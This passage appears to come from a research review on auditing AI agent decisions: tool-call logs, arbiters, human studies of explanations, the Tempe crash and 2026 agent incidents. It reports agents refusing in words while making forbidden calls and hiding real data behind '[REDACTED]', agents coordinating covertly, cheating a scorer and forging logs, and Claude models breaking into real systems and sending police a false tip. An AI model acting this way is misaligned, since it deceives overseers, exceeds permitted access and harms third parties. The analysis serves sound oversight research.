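### Whether stated reasons drive actions

An orchestrator's stated reasons could spare an overseer this work if they are what caused its actions. For example, an orchestrator might write "I need current data, so I will search the web" before it searches. To test whether the stated reason caused the search, one can change the reason and see whether the action changes too.

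In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) ran a similar test on a GPT-4o agent that answered questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics. Khanzadeh replaced the first step of the agent's reasoning with one that contradicted it, let the agent continue, and had another language model score how similar the new answer was to the original. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of mathematics cases. In one example, the altered step denied that humans were warming the climate, but the final answer was almost identical to the original.

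Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning on factual questions is mostly "Reasoning Theater" and that the real decision comes from the model's existing knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the agent wrote every step after the altered one afresh and, according to Khanzadeh, often corrected the contradiction. Suppose the second step reads "That is wrong, because the evidence shows that human emissions cause warming". The final answer could then depend entirely on that step, even though changing the first made no difference. To show that the written reasoning had no effect, a tester would also have to control the later steps.

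It's also unclear how many cases there were. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but discusses the results of 30 audits. The three percentages can't all come from those 30, because a rounded 96% requires at least 23 cases and a rounded 92% requires at least another 12.

The difference between subjects still suggests that stated reasons may be more faithful when the model can't reach the conclusion from memory. A model can recall a well-known fact whatever its notes contain, but it usually needs its intermediate results to finish a calculation.

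Choosing a tool is a different task from answering a question, so the result may not carry over to orchestrators. A more direct test would be to restore the saved state from just before the choice, change "I need current data" to "I need to do some arithmetic", and see whether the orchestrator picks a calculator instead of a search engine. If it still searches, the tester should check whether it first wrote a correction.

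### Requested calls, executed calls and missing calls

An agent's stated reason may or may not be faithful. Whether a tool ran is a matter of fact, but a reader who relies on the agent's text can still get it wrong.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Most of the agents were based on older models such as GPT-4o. The correct results could be recomputed from the simulators, so a program could check which tools had run, with what arguments, and whether the values in the answer came from the right results.

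In one experiment, Gurram intercepted the first tool call after the model had written it, changed one argument to a wrong but valid value, and let the agent continue with the result. For example, if the agent asked for the weather in London, the tool might receive "Manchester". Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers was 52.4% without the change and 74.5% with it. In the pairs where at least one call ran and none failed in the altered run, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Those pairs were selected partly by what happened after the change, so the larger increase isn't a clean estimate of the change's effect.

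The change turned 286 correct outcomes into wrong ones. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 152 of those 157, its original request had been correct. A log containing only requested calls would show a correct request for London followed by a wrong temperature, and an investigator would probably suspect the weather service. Gurram's logs contained both versions of the call, which makes the substitution obvious. Faulty software between a model and its tools could cause the same kind of error outside an experiment.

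Checking only the final answers would have missed most of the damage. A panel of three language models compared each answer with a short description of the task and found an increase in errors of only 2.5 percentage points. The descriptions didn't contain the correct values, so the panel couldn't reliably detect that the temperature belonged to another city.

Some agents reported results from tools that had never run. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, and these are lower bounds. The surrounding software caused much of the problem. No tool ran in 469 runs of commercial models, and in 462 of those the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before executing the request. The text then contained a sensible request and a plausible result, with no tool output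 between them.

Rates of this kind depend heavily on the interface. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with Gurram's software and in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls. The software that executes a tool should write the log entry for it, and a result without an entry should raise an alarm.

Missing calls can also make an intervention's results misleading. In an earlier version of the study, Gemini-2.0-Flash appeared to reject 95% of the altered arguments. Later analysis showed that it had called almost no tools, so there was usually nothing to alter, and Gurram withdrew the measure. A swap test on a call that never ran will always show no difference, which is no evidence that the agent can cope with bad inputs.

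### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent's text can also be misleading about calls that did run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for working with sensitive data in fields such as medicine, finance and law, then asked for data the models should not retrieve. Many requests used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The researchers used a fixed set of rules to classify each tool call as permitted or forbidden, and searched the final text for typical phrases to identify refusals.

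In one version, the instructions told the model to verify that a request was authorised before calling any tool. Even then, in 219 of about 4,500 runs, the model refused in its text but also made a forbidden call. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79.3% of the runs in which its final text refused, compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Not all of these runs are contradictions. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text the model wrote after its last tool call, so a model might open the patient records, see what they contain, and then decline to pass them on. Opening the records still breaks the rule, but the refusal may be sincere.

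Other cases are harder to excuse. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive values, such as social security numbers, with "[REDACTED]" in its text but passed the actual values to a tool. Someone who read only the conversation would think the agent was being careful with personal data.

A stated reason can also mislead a reader who stops too early. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the request as a jailbreak and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then requested four production credentials anyway, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The end of that reasoning matches the action quite well, but a monitor that looked for signs of caution would have predicted a refusal. A keyword search put 222 of the model's 254 unsafe runs in the same category, although nobody had checked the search's accuracy.

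### Language models as arbiters

The orchestrators described so far choose a worker and write its instructions. A language model can also act as an arbiter in a narrower sense, by choosing among actions already proposed. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind that operates websites. At each step, gpt-oss-120b proposes several actions, and another language model groups the proposals that mean the same thing. The arbiter, also gpt-oss-120b, reads the page, the groups and the number of votes for each, then picks an action.

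The proposals are repeated samples from one model, so they don't represent different objectives. But the design has an advantage for studying arbiters. Majority voting provides an obvious alternative choice at each step, so it's possible to ask whether the arbiter improved on it. Lee and colleagues measured how far the proposals agreed in two ways, where p(a) is the share of votes for action a:

margin = p(most popular action) − p(second most popular action)

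entropy = −Σ p(a) log p(a), summed over the proposed actions

If nine of ten proposals are to open the "Orders" page and one is to open "Reports", the margin is 0.8 and the entropy is low. If the proposals split 4–3–3, the margin is 0.1 and the entropy is high.

The arbiter raised the success rate from 42.4% to 42.8% on one set of web tasks and from 20.2% to 27.4% on another. However, compared with majority voting, it gave a net loss of 4.4% on tasks where the votes mostly agreed and a net gain of 4–6% on tasks where they were more divided.

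Lee and colleagues traced the losses to steps where the arbiter overruled a strong majority (a margin above 0.7). The success rate was 46.9% for tasks with no such override, 35.0% for tasks with at least one, and 29.6% for tasks with two or more. This comparison alone can't show that the overrides caused the failures, because a run that is going badly may last longer and give the arbiter more chances to overrule a majority.

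Changing the rule gives better evidence. Lee and colleagues used the majority's choice when the votes agreed and called the arbiter only when they were divided. Success on the first set of tasks rose to 47.9% with the best threshold for counting votes as divided, and averaged 45.6% across all the thresholds they tried. Both rates were higher than when the arbiter was called every time.

Vote counts are easy to log and useful to an overseer. A step in which the agent opened "Reports" looks unremarkable unless the log also records that nine of ten proposals were for "Orders", which makes the step an obvious candidate for a replay. The counts don't show why the arbiter disagreed, and a stated reason for the override would have to be tested like any other.

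### Arbiters written as rules

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing the arbiter as explicit rules. *From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes ArbiterOS, a design in which a language model does the work and a separate, deterministic program called a governor checks that work against written policies. ArbiterOS would apply its policies automatically, whereas in several existing frameworks, such as OpenAI's AgentKit, developers add safety checks to the workflow by hand and may forget one. The paper supports its proposal with arguments about the architecture, not measured results.

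A governor usually decides whether a proposed action may go ahead, which is a simpler job than choosing among rival modules:

decision = rule(proposed call, facts about the user and the current state)

Suppose a hospital's rule allows only doctors to open patient records. The log contains the proposed call, the user's role ("receptionist"), the version of the rule and the decision ("blocked"). Anyone with a copy of the rule can apply it to the logged call and get the same decision. They can also work out what the decision would have been for a doctor, without restarting the agent.

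| Arbiter | What a reader needs to reproduce a choice | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| majority vote | the grouped proposals and their counts | why the model made those proposals, and how another model grouped them |
| language model | the full prompt, the same model and its random draws | why the arbiter preferred one proposal |
| written rule | the proposed call, the facts the rule uses and the rule's version | why the model made the proposal |

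The last column of the table shows the main limitation of rules. The hospital's log fully explains why the governor blocked the call, but an overseer may care more about why the agent tried to open the records.

Cartagena and Teixeira ran their agents under written rules that either logged forbidden calls silently or blocked them. Silent logging made no detectable difference to behaviour, as expected, since the models had no sign of it. Blocking reduced the share of runs in which personal data appeared in the text by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. But the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the test could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. A log that left out blocked attempts would therefore make the agents look better behaved than they were.

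A decision that anyone can recompute may still be bad. Liu's Acrobot arbiter followed its rules exactly and did worse than chance. In Cartagena and Teixeira's control tests, the rules flagged 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests, and 14.2% of those by DeepSeek V3.2. Some of these flags were reasonable. In one flagged run, the user asked about a single setting, and DeepSeek found it but then requested the entire configuration, including its secrets.

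Rules applied to one call at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several calls. An agent might look up a customer's name, then an address, then the dates when the house will be empty, and each call could be harmless by itself. A rule applied to the whole history could catch some of these sequences, but nobody could recompute its decision unless the log preserved that history.

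## Studies of people who read the explanations

A log can contain the real reason for a decision without helping the person who reads it. Researchers first studied how people use explanations from small game-playing agents that add up the scores of several components. They usually showed people *reward bars*, which display each component's Q-value for an action. In 2025 and 2026, several groups turned to the written reasoning and traces of language models.

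### Reward bars in a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. The study used an agent that played a simple strategy game, in which it had to attack one of four objects at each decision point. The agent had six components, including one for damage to enemy forts and another for damage to friendly ones.

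All participants watched the same 14 decisions. They predicted the agent's target, then saw what it did, together with reward bars, saliency maps (images that highlight the parts of the input that most affect a score), both or neither. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a list of the agent's main principles.

| Comparison of description scores | F | p | Share of variation explained |
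|---|---|---|---|
| Both displays against neither | 8.37 | 0.005 | 12% |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who didn't | 6.45 | 0.012 | 5% |
| Everyone who saw maps against everyone who didn't | 3.00 | 0.086 | 2% |

(The last column follows from the F values.) Only the group that saw both displays did significantly better than the group that saw neither. The second row suggests that the bars helped, but about half of the people who saw bars also saw maps, so it doesn't establish that bars alone are enough. Even in the first row, most of the variation between people was unrelated to the display.

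The bars did expose a fault. The agent's components predicted heavy penalties for harming friendly units even when the agent was about to attack an enemy, though the trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit if it had another choice. These predictions came from Sarsa and still reflected the agent's random moves during training. Eight participants pointed out this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the bars, but most of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars didn't mention it.

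Someone who can describe an agent's aims fairly well may still be unable to predict what it will do next. No group in the study got better at predicting as it saw more explanations. At some decisions, no group did better than random guessing among the four targets. In one of these, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who saw only the bars predicted wrongly. At three other decisions, people with both displays predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

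### Recognising an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare pairs of rewards, such as those for driving fast and changing lanes, and say which one an agent prioritised or whether it prioritised neither. In one study 127 people judged four driving agents, and in another 159 people judged three Pac-Man agents.

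Some participants saw still images with reward bars, and the others saw short videos without bars. The researchers showed either a random sample of moments or moments when the agent's choice of action made a large difference to its expected reward. Bars improved accuracy in both studies (p below 0.02 for driving and below 0.001 for Pac-Man). Choosing important moments made a significant difference only in Pac-Man, and only for people without bars.

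The combination may have helped with close calls. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and people judged its priorities correctly at these rates:

| | Random moments | Important moments |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 18% | 26% |
| Images with reward bars | 44% | 55% |

The 95% confidence interval for the best result runs from 41% to 69%, so the gap between 44% and 55% could easily be chance.

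The task in the Pac-Man study suited reward bars especially well. The bars display the agents' Q-values, which the researchers had partly relied on to determine the agents' true priorities. People who saw the bars therefore had some of the evidence behind the correct answers. Even so, the general finding has support from *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), which reports that explaining an agent's trade-offs helped people understand them and judge whether its decisions were appropriate.

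Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added videos of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In these videos, a second car, shown in red, takes the agent's second-best action and then follows the agent's usual policy for a few steps, so viewers can watch the two outcomes diverge. In one study, 115 people each saw one of three types of explanation, and in another, 49 people saw all three.

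| What people saw | Correct, 115 people | Correct, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Summary videos without an explanation | 31% | not tested |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Alternative outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The difference is large. Based on the test statistics from the larger study, a random person in the combined group would outscore a random person in the bars-only group about 76% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

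It is less clear whether either explanation alone beat guessing. Amitai and colleagues call both better than random, but their sample question offers two answers. If the other questions did too, scores of 42% and 45% would be worse than chance. In a further experiment, the researchers showed moments in proportion to how often the agent encountered them. On the less informative moments, each explanation alone did worse than chance, and only the combination did better. Most entries in an arbitration log record ordinary moments, so an overseer who opens entries at random will mostly see the kind that people found hardest to interpret.

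### Separate safety modules

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing modular agents with a jointly trained one. Its three agents steer towards a goal while avoiding obstacles. Two have a task module and a separate safety module, while the third learned both aims together. The study's 270 participants, 30 for each combination of agent and explanation, answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky situation, why, and whether it would succeed.

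The fullest explanation was a graph of the agent's behaviour that included estimates of reward and risk. For the modular agents, it also labelled moves as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", much like entries in an arbitration log.

| Agent | Correct with estimates only | Correct with graph only | Correct with full explanation | Steps where the label matched the module that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
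| AdvExRL (separate safety module) | 74% | 80% | 81% | 59% |
| RRL-MF (separate safety module) | 69% | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| SQRL (joint training) | 63% | 73% | 72% | no labels |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that separate safety modules make agents easier to interpret, but their evidence is thin. With the full explanation, the gap between AdvExRL and SQRL corresponds to 73 correct answers out of 90 versus 65, and the paper gives no significance test for it. With the graph alone, people understood RRL-MF much less well than the jointly trained agent. The agents also differed in how safely they behaved, which may have made some easier to predict regardless of their design.

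The labels can also be wrong about a particular step, as the last column shows, because each one covers a group of similar situations and names the module that acted most often in them. People did best with AdvExRL, although its labels were wrong on 41% of steps. They could score well without noticing the errors because no question was about which module had acted.

### Feeling informed and answering correctly

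People's opinions of an explanation are a poor measure of how much it helps them. When Amitai and colleagues asked the 49 people who had seen all three types of explanation to rank them, 53% put the combination last and 57% put the alternative-outcome videos first, although the combination had produced the most correct answers and the alternative-outcome videos the fewest. In the larger study, the group that saw only summary videos was right least often but had the highest average satisfaction (5.4 out of 7), though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

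In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this gap directly. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with one of four goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to name an agent's goal from an explanation. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

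| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Next action, described in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the agent almost as well from a description of its next action as from the video, but with the description their answers were barely better than guesses. When they were very confident, they did worse than guessing. An overseer's report that a log is clear is therefore weak evidence that the log works, and a short quiz about the agent's behaviour would be a better test.

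The predicted rewards helped less than one might expect from the earlier success of reward bars. People who saw them did better than guessing mainly on the agent that tried to lose a life, which they could recognise by its negative rewards. The predictions showed the size and timing of rewards but not the objective behind each one. Reward bars label the objective, which is probably much of the reason they helped people identify priorities.

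### People supervising tool-using agents

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people follow traces written in ordinary language rather than Q-values. In the study, 80 people read the reasoning that two language models had written while solving school mathematics problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones. Deleting one of the four made the model write something different in place of the target, while deleting any of the others made no real difference. Participants had to find the influential sentence and were shown the replacement as a hint.

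Readers asked which earlier sentence a later one depended on were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, the model's statement that each sprint was 60 metres depended on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, not on the earlier sentence that gave the distance. A reader would naturally choose the sentence with the distance, but the distance was also in the original problem, so deleting that sentence changed nothing. The test measures what influences the next sentence, which may differ from what determines the final answer. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of inferring a chain of causes just from reading a trace.

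Readers do much better when the trace records actions and they have a specific question to answer. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, gave 20 people multiple-choice questions about what a coding agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. With a diagram of the agent's steps, they answered 95% correctly and took 44 seconds per question. With the ordinary log, they answered 76% correctly and took 100 seconds.

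An overseer usually has to find out whether anything is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a ticket price it couldn't find, and only three of those six participants noticed.

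The researchers then tried different summaries of finished runs. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between displays. Those who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the last study, the researchers linked a checklist to the full trace and compared it with the trace alone:

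| | Trace alone | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |

People caught exactly as many wrong answers with the checklist as without it, based on counts derived from the published averages. They caught them faster, but were also more confident about the ones they missed. The effect was 0.18 standard deviations for accuracy and 0.85 for that misplaced confidence. With only 12 people, the second figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.01 to 1.88).

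A person may contribute most by checking results against knowledge the agents lack. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments by a team of one human, a lead agent and several sub-agents. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the sub-agents' errors in the three experiments. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense.

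### When the record itself is wrong

Nobody in those studies had to notice a false record, because the reward bars always showed the values that the agent added up to choose its action, though those values could be poor forecasts, as in the strategy game. The agents were also small, with three to six named components, and the researchers chose which moments people saw. An overseer with thousands of log entries has to decide which to open and can't assume that their labels are right.

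A participant in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The participant believed the log, which falsely listed three items in the cart when the browser showed only two. The study's checklist could repeat such errors because it gave a requirement a green tick whenever the trace recorded it as met. The researchers suspect that wrong ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

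Published records can contain much larger errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records of agents handling airline tasks. In 68% of them, the list of the agent's actions included actions by the grading software. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the list showed the complete correct sequence of actions.

None of these studies measured how often people notice such errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined how traces affect an overseer's decisions, but its overseers were language models that could always see a review containing the contrary evidence. It leaves open whether a trace can hide an error from overseers who can't see such evidence. Researchers could test this directly with people, and fairly cheaply, by swapping the module names on some entries of an accurate arbitration log and asking readers to find the false ones.

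## Records from deployed systems and incident investigations

After an accident, investigators must rely on whatever the software saved, which is rarely an arbitration log in the strict sense. One of the cases in this section involves a driving system built from separate components. The others involve language-model agents, whose transcripts contain requests, results and stated reasons. All are case reports of failures, so they can't show how often such records are good enough.

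### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in 2019. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, which classified the objects around it, predicted their paths and then planned the car's motion. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

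Uber gave the investigators its recorded data and a playback of the sensor readings. From these they reconstructed how the software had interpreted the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | radar | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | lidar | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | lidar | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | lidar | along the next lane |
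| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | lidar | switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | lidar | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | lidar | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | lidar | not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | lidar | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

(Lidar measures distance with laser light.) The car was doing about 44 mph for most of this time and hit her at 39 mph.

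The records show that the sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using its history of where she had been. At 2.6 seconds, it had just relabelled her as a bicycle, so it had no history to use and treated her as stationary. At 2.5 seconds, the label had not changed and the software predicted movement, but along the lane instead of across it.

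The sensor column is the closest thing in the case to an arbitration log. Uber's software prioritised some sensors over others and recent observations over older ones. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar estimated the woman's speed. When the lidar classified her at 5.2 seconds, the software treated her as a new object and could not determine her speed. The published timeline lists the sensor behind each classification but not the other sensors' outputs at that moment.

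The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second because engineers were worried about false alarms. During that second, the software would check the hazard or the operator would take over, but the software gave the operator no alert. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

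The software's earlier predictions probably mattered more than the braking delay. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² but could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. When the delay began, only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph. Investigators estimated that a driver who began braking about two seconds before impact, as hard as the car allowed, could have stopped in time. At that moment, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

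The car had another module, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, that might have saved her, but it shut down whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and because the car's brake module had no way to arbitrate by assigning priority if both systems sent it braking commands.

Volvo later simulated how its braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, a standard car of the same model also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot. This is close to a swap test. The car's records could not have shown this, because the Volvo braking system was off and recorded nothing about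 what it would have done.

Separate records also let the investigators check the operator's account and Uber's data. The operator told them that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her flag unusual events. The tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed that she had been streaming a television programme. The investigators also compared Uber's data on the car's movements with data from Volvo's own recorders and found that the two agreed.

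The driving records could not show why Uber had built the software this way or why supervisors hadn't noticed the operator's habits. The software's design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered such people. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed such videos. The NTSB based its criticism of the company's safety culture on interviews and policies as well as data from the car.

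Separate components made it easier to identify repairs. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification, phased out the delay, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It also moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking system on. Because the company changed so much, the list doesn't show which repair would have been enough by itself.

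### Modular and end-to-end driving software

The modular design that helped the investigators also contributed to the crash, because the woman's tracking history was lost between classification and prediction. Companies that build driving software still disagree about whether it is worth dividing the software into separate modules.

Tesla uses an *end-to-end* network, trained as a whole to turn camera images and other inputs into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in October 2025 that modular systems may be easier to debug at first, but that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined. In one of his examples, a car should wait for birds that are crossing the road but go around birds that intend to stay there, a difference that is hard to pass on through a fixed list of categories. Uber's categories had a similar weakness,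 because the label "bicycle" didn't show that someone was pushing the bicycle across the road.

In December 2025, Waymo described a design between modular and end-to-end. It trains its system end to end but keeps an explicit representation of objects and roads inside it, and a separate layer checks the planned path before the car follows it. Tesla says its network can also produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. The two designs therefore differ less than the terms "modular" and "end-to-end" suggest.

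An investigator needs to know whether the car's driving depends on the readable output. Uber's planner used the predicted path, so a wrong path explained why the car didn't brake. In an end-to-end network, a picture produced from some of the network's internal values could show a pedestrian correctly while the braking depended on other values. A tester could check this by changing the values used to produce the picture and seeing whether the braking changes.

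US regulators haven't chosen between the designs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's crash-reporting order, amended in June 2025, covers both. Under the order, companies report the facts of a crash rather than the outputs of each component.

### Agents that were meant to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Greenblatt, a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) had been using an unsanctioned channel. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages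 on a shared board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The case shows what can go wrong when people rely on a diagram of separate parts, although these agents were not modules under an arbiter. If the sandboxes had isolated the agents, an investigator could have explained each agent's behaviour from its own transcript. Suppose an agent abandoned its task halfway through to follow a new plan it had read on the board. A reader with only that agent's instructions and tool results might conclude that it had thought of the plan itself. A replay without the board's messages would also start from the wrong information, which breaks one of the conditions for exact replay.

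The investigators used the records to establish how much the agents communicated and how that communication developed. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test, and that they then spent days trying together to get the scoring software to accept it. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. That conclusion is less certain than the message count because it depends on interpreting what the agents wrote and did.

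Some of the records were also unreliable. The agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. In Tempe, investigators could compare two companies' recorders. For agents that can alter their own logs, the equivalent is a second record kept by software the agents can't reach, so that investigators can detect forgery by comparing the two.

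The investigators also depended on the company for access. According to the report's opening, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact the report, though according to the opening it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The NTSB, by contrast, is a government agency with legal powers to obtain evidence.

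According to a July report in The Decoder, METR had already proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth. Investigators would try to determine which "motives" led to the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations or at least review them.

### Months between recording and noticing

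Even complete records help only if someone looks at them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a case in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a real website to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

The model was supposed to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

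The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

Anthropic's earlier incidents took even longer to find. All of these happened during cybersecurity tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems:

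| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| earliest of the first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 |

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started searching its transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. The evidence in the April transcripts was evidently clear enough to find quickly, but nobody had looked for it for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. The company acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

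The first search also missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search covered only runs in which staff believed Claude could have had internet access. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that some other runs had internet access too.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, though it depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct by another. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the false tip. The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic considers the actions in its October report much less severe. However,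 a search designed to find break-ins may miss other misconduct, such as an invented witness statement.

Explaining the incidents was harder than finding them. Anthropic's July report attributes the break-ins largely to Claude's false belief, based on its instructions, that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. The evidence includes reasoning the models wrote at the time. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided the environment must be staged, partly because the date was 2026.

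A false belief can't be the whole explanation, because in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in writing that its target was real and still didn't stop. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic suggests that Claude might have behaved differently if the instructions had told it that it had internet access. Rerunning the saved tasks in a properly closed environment, with only that statement changed, would test this directly.

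A modular design probably wouldn't have shortened the delays much, since ordinary transcripts already recorded what Claude did. An automatic alert for certain actions, such as submitting a form on a live website, would have been more useful. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

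### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, or to monitoring it in use. The article doesn't require systems to log rejected alternatives, scores or reasons, so an agent with an arbiter could probably comply without saving what its other modules had proposed.

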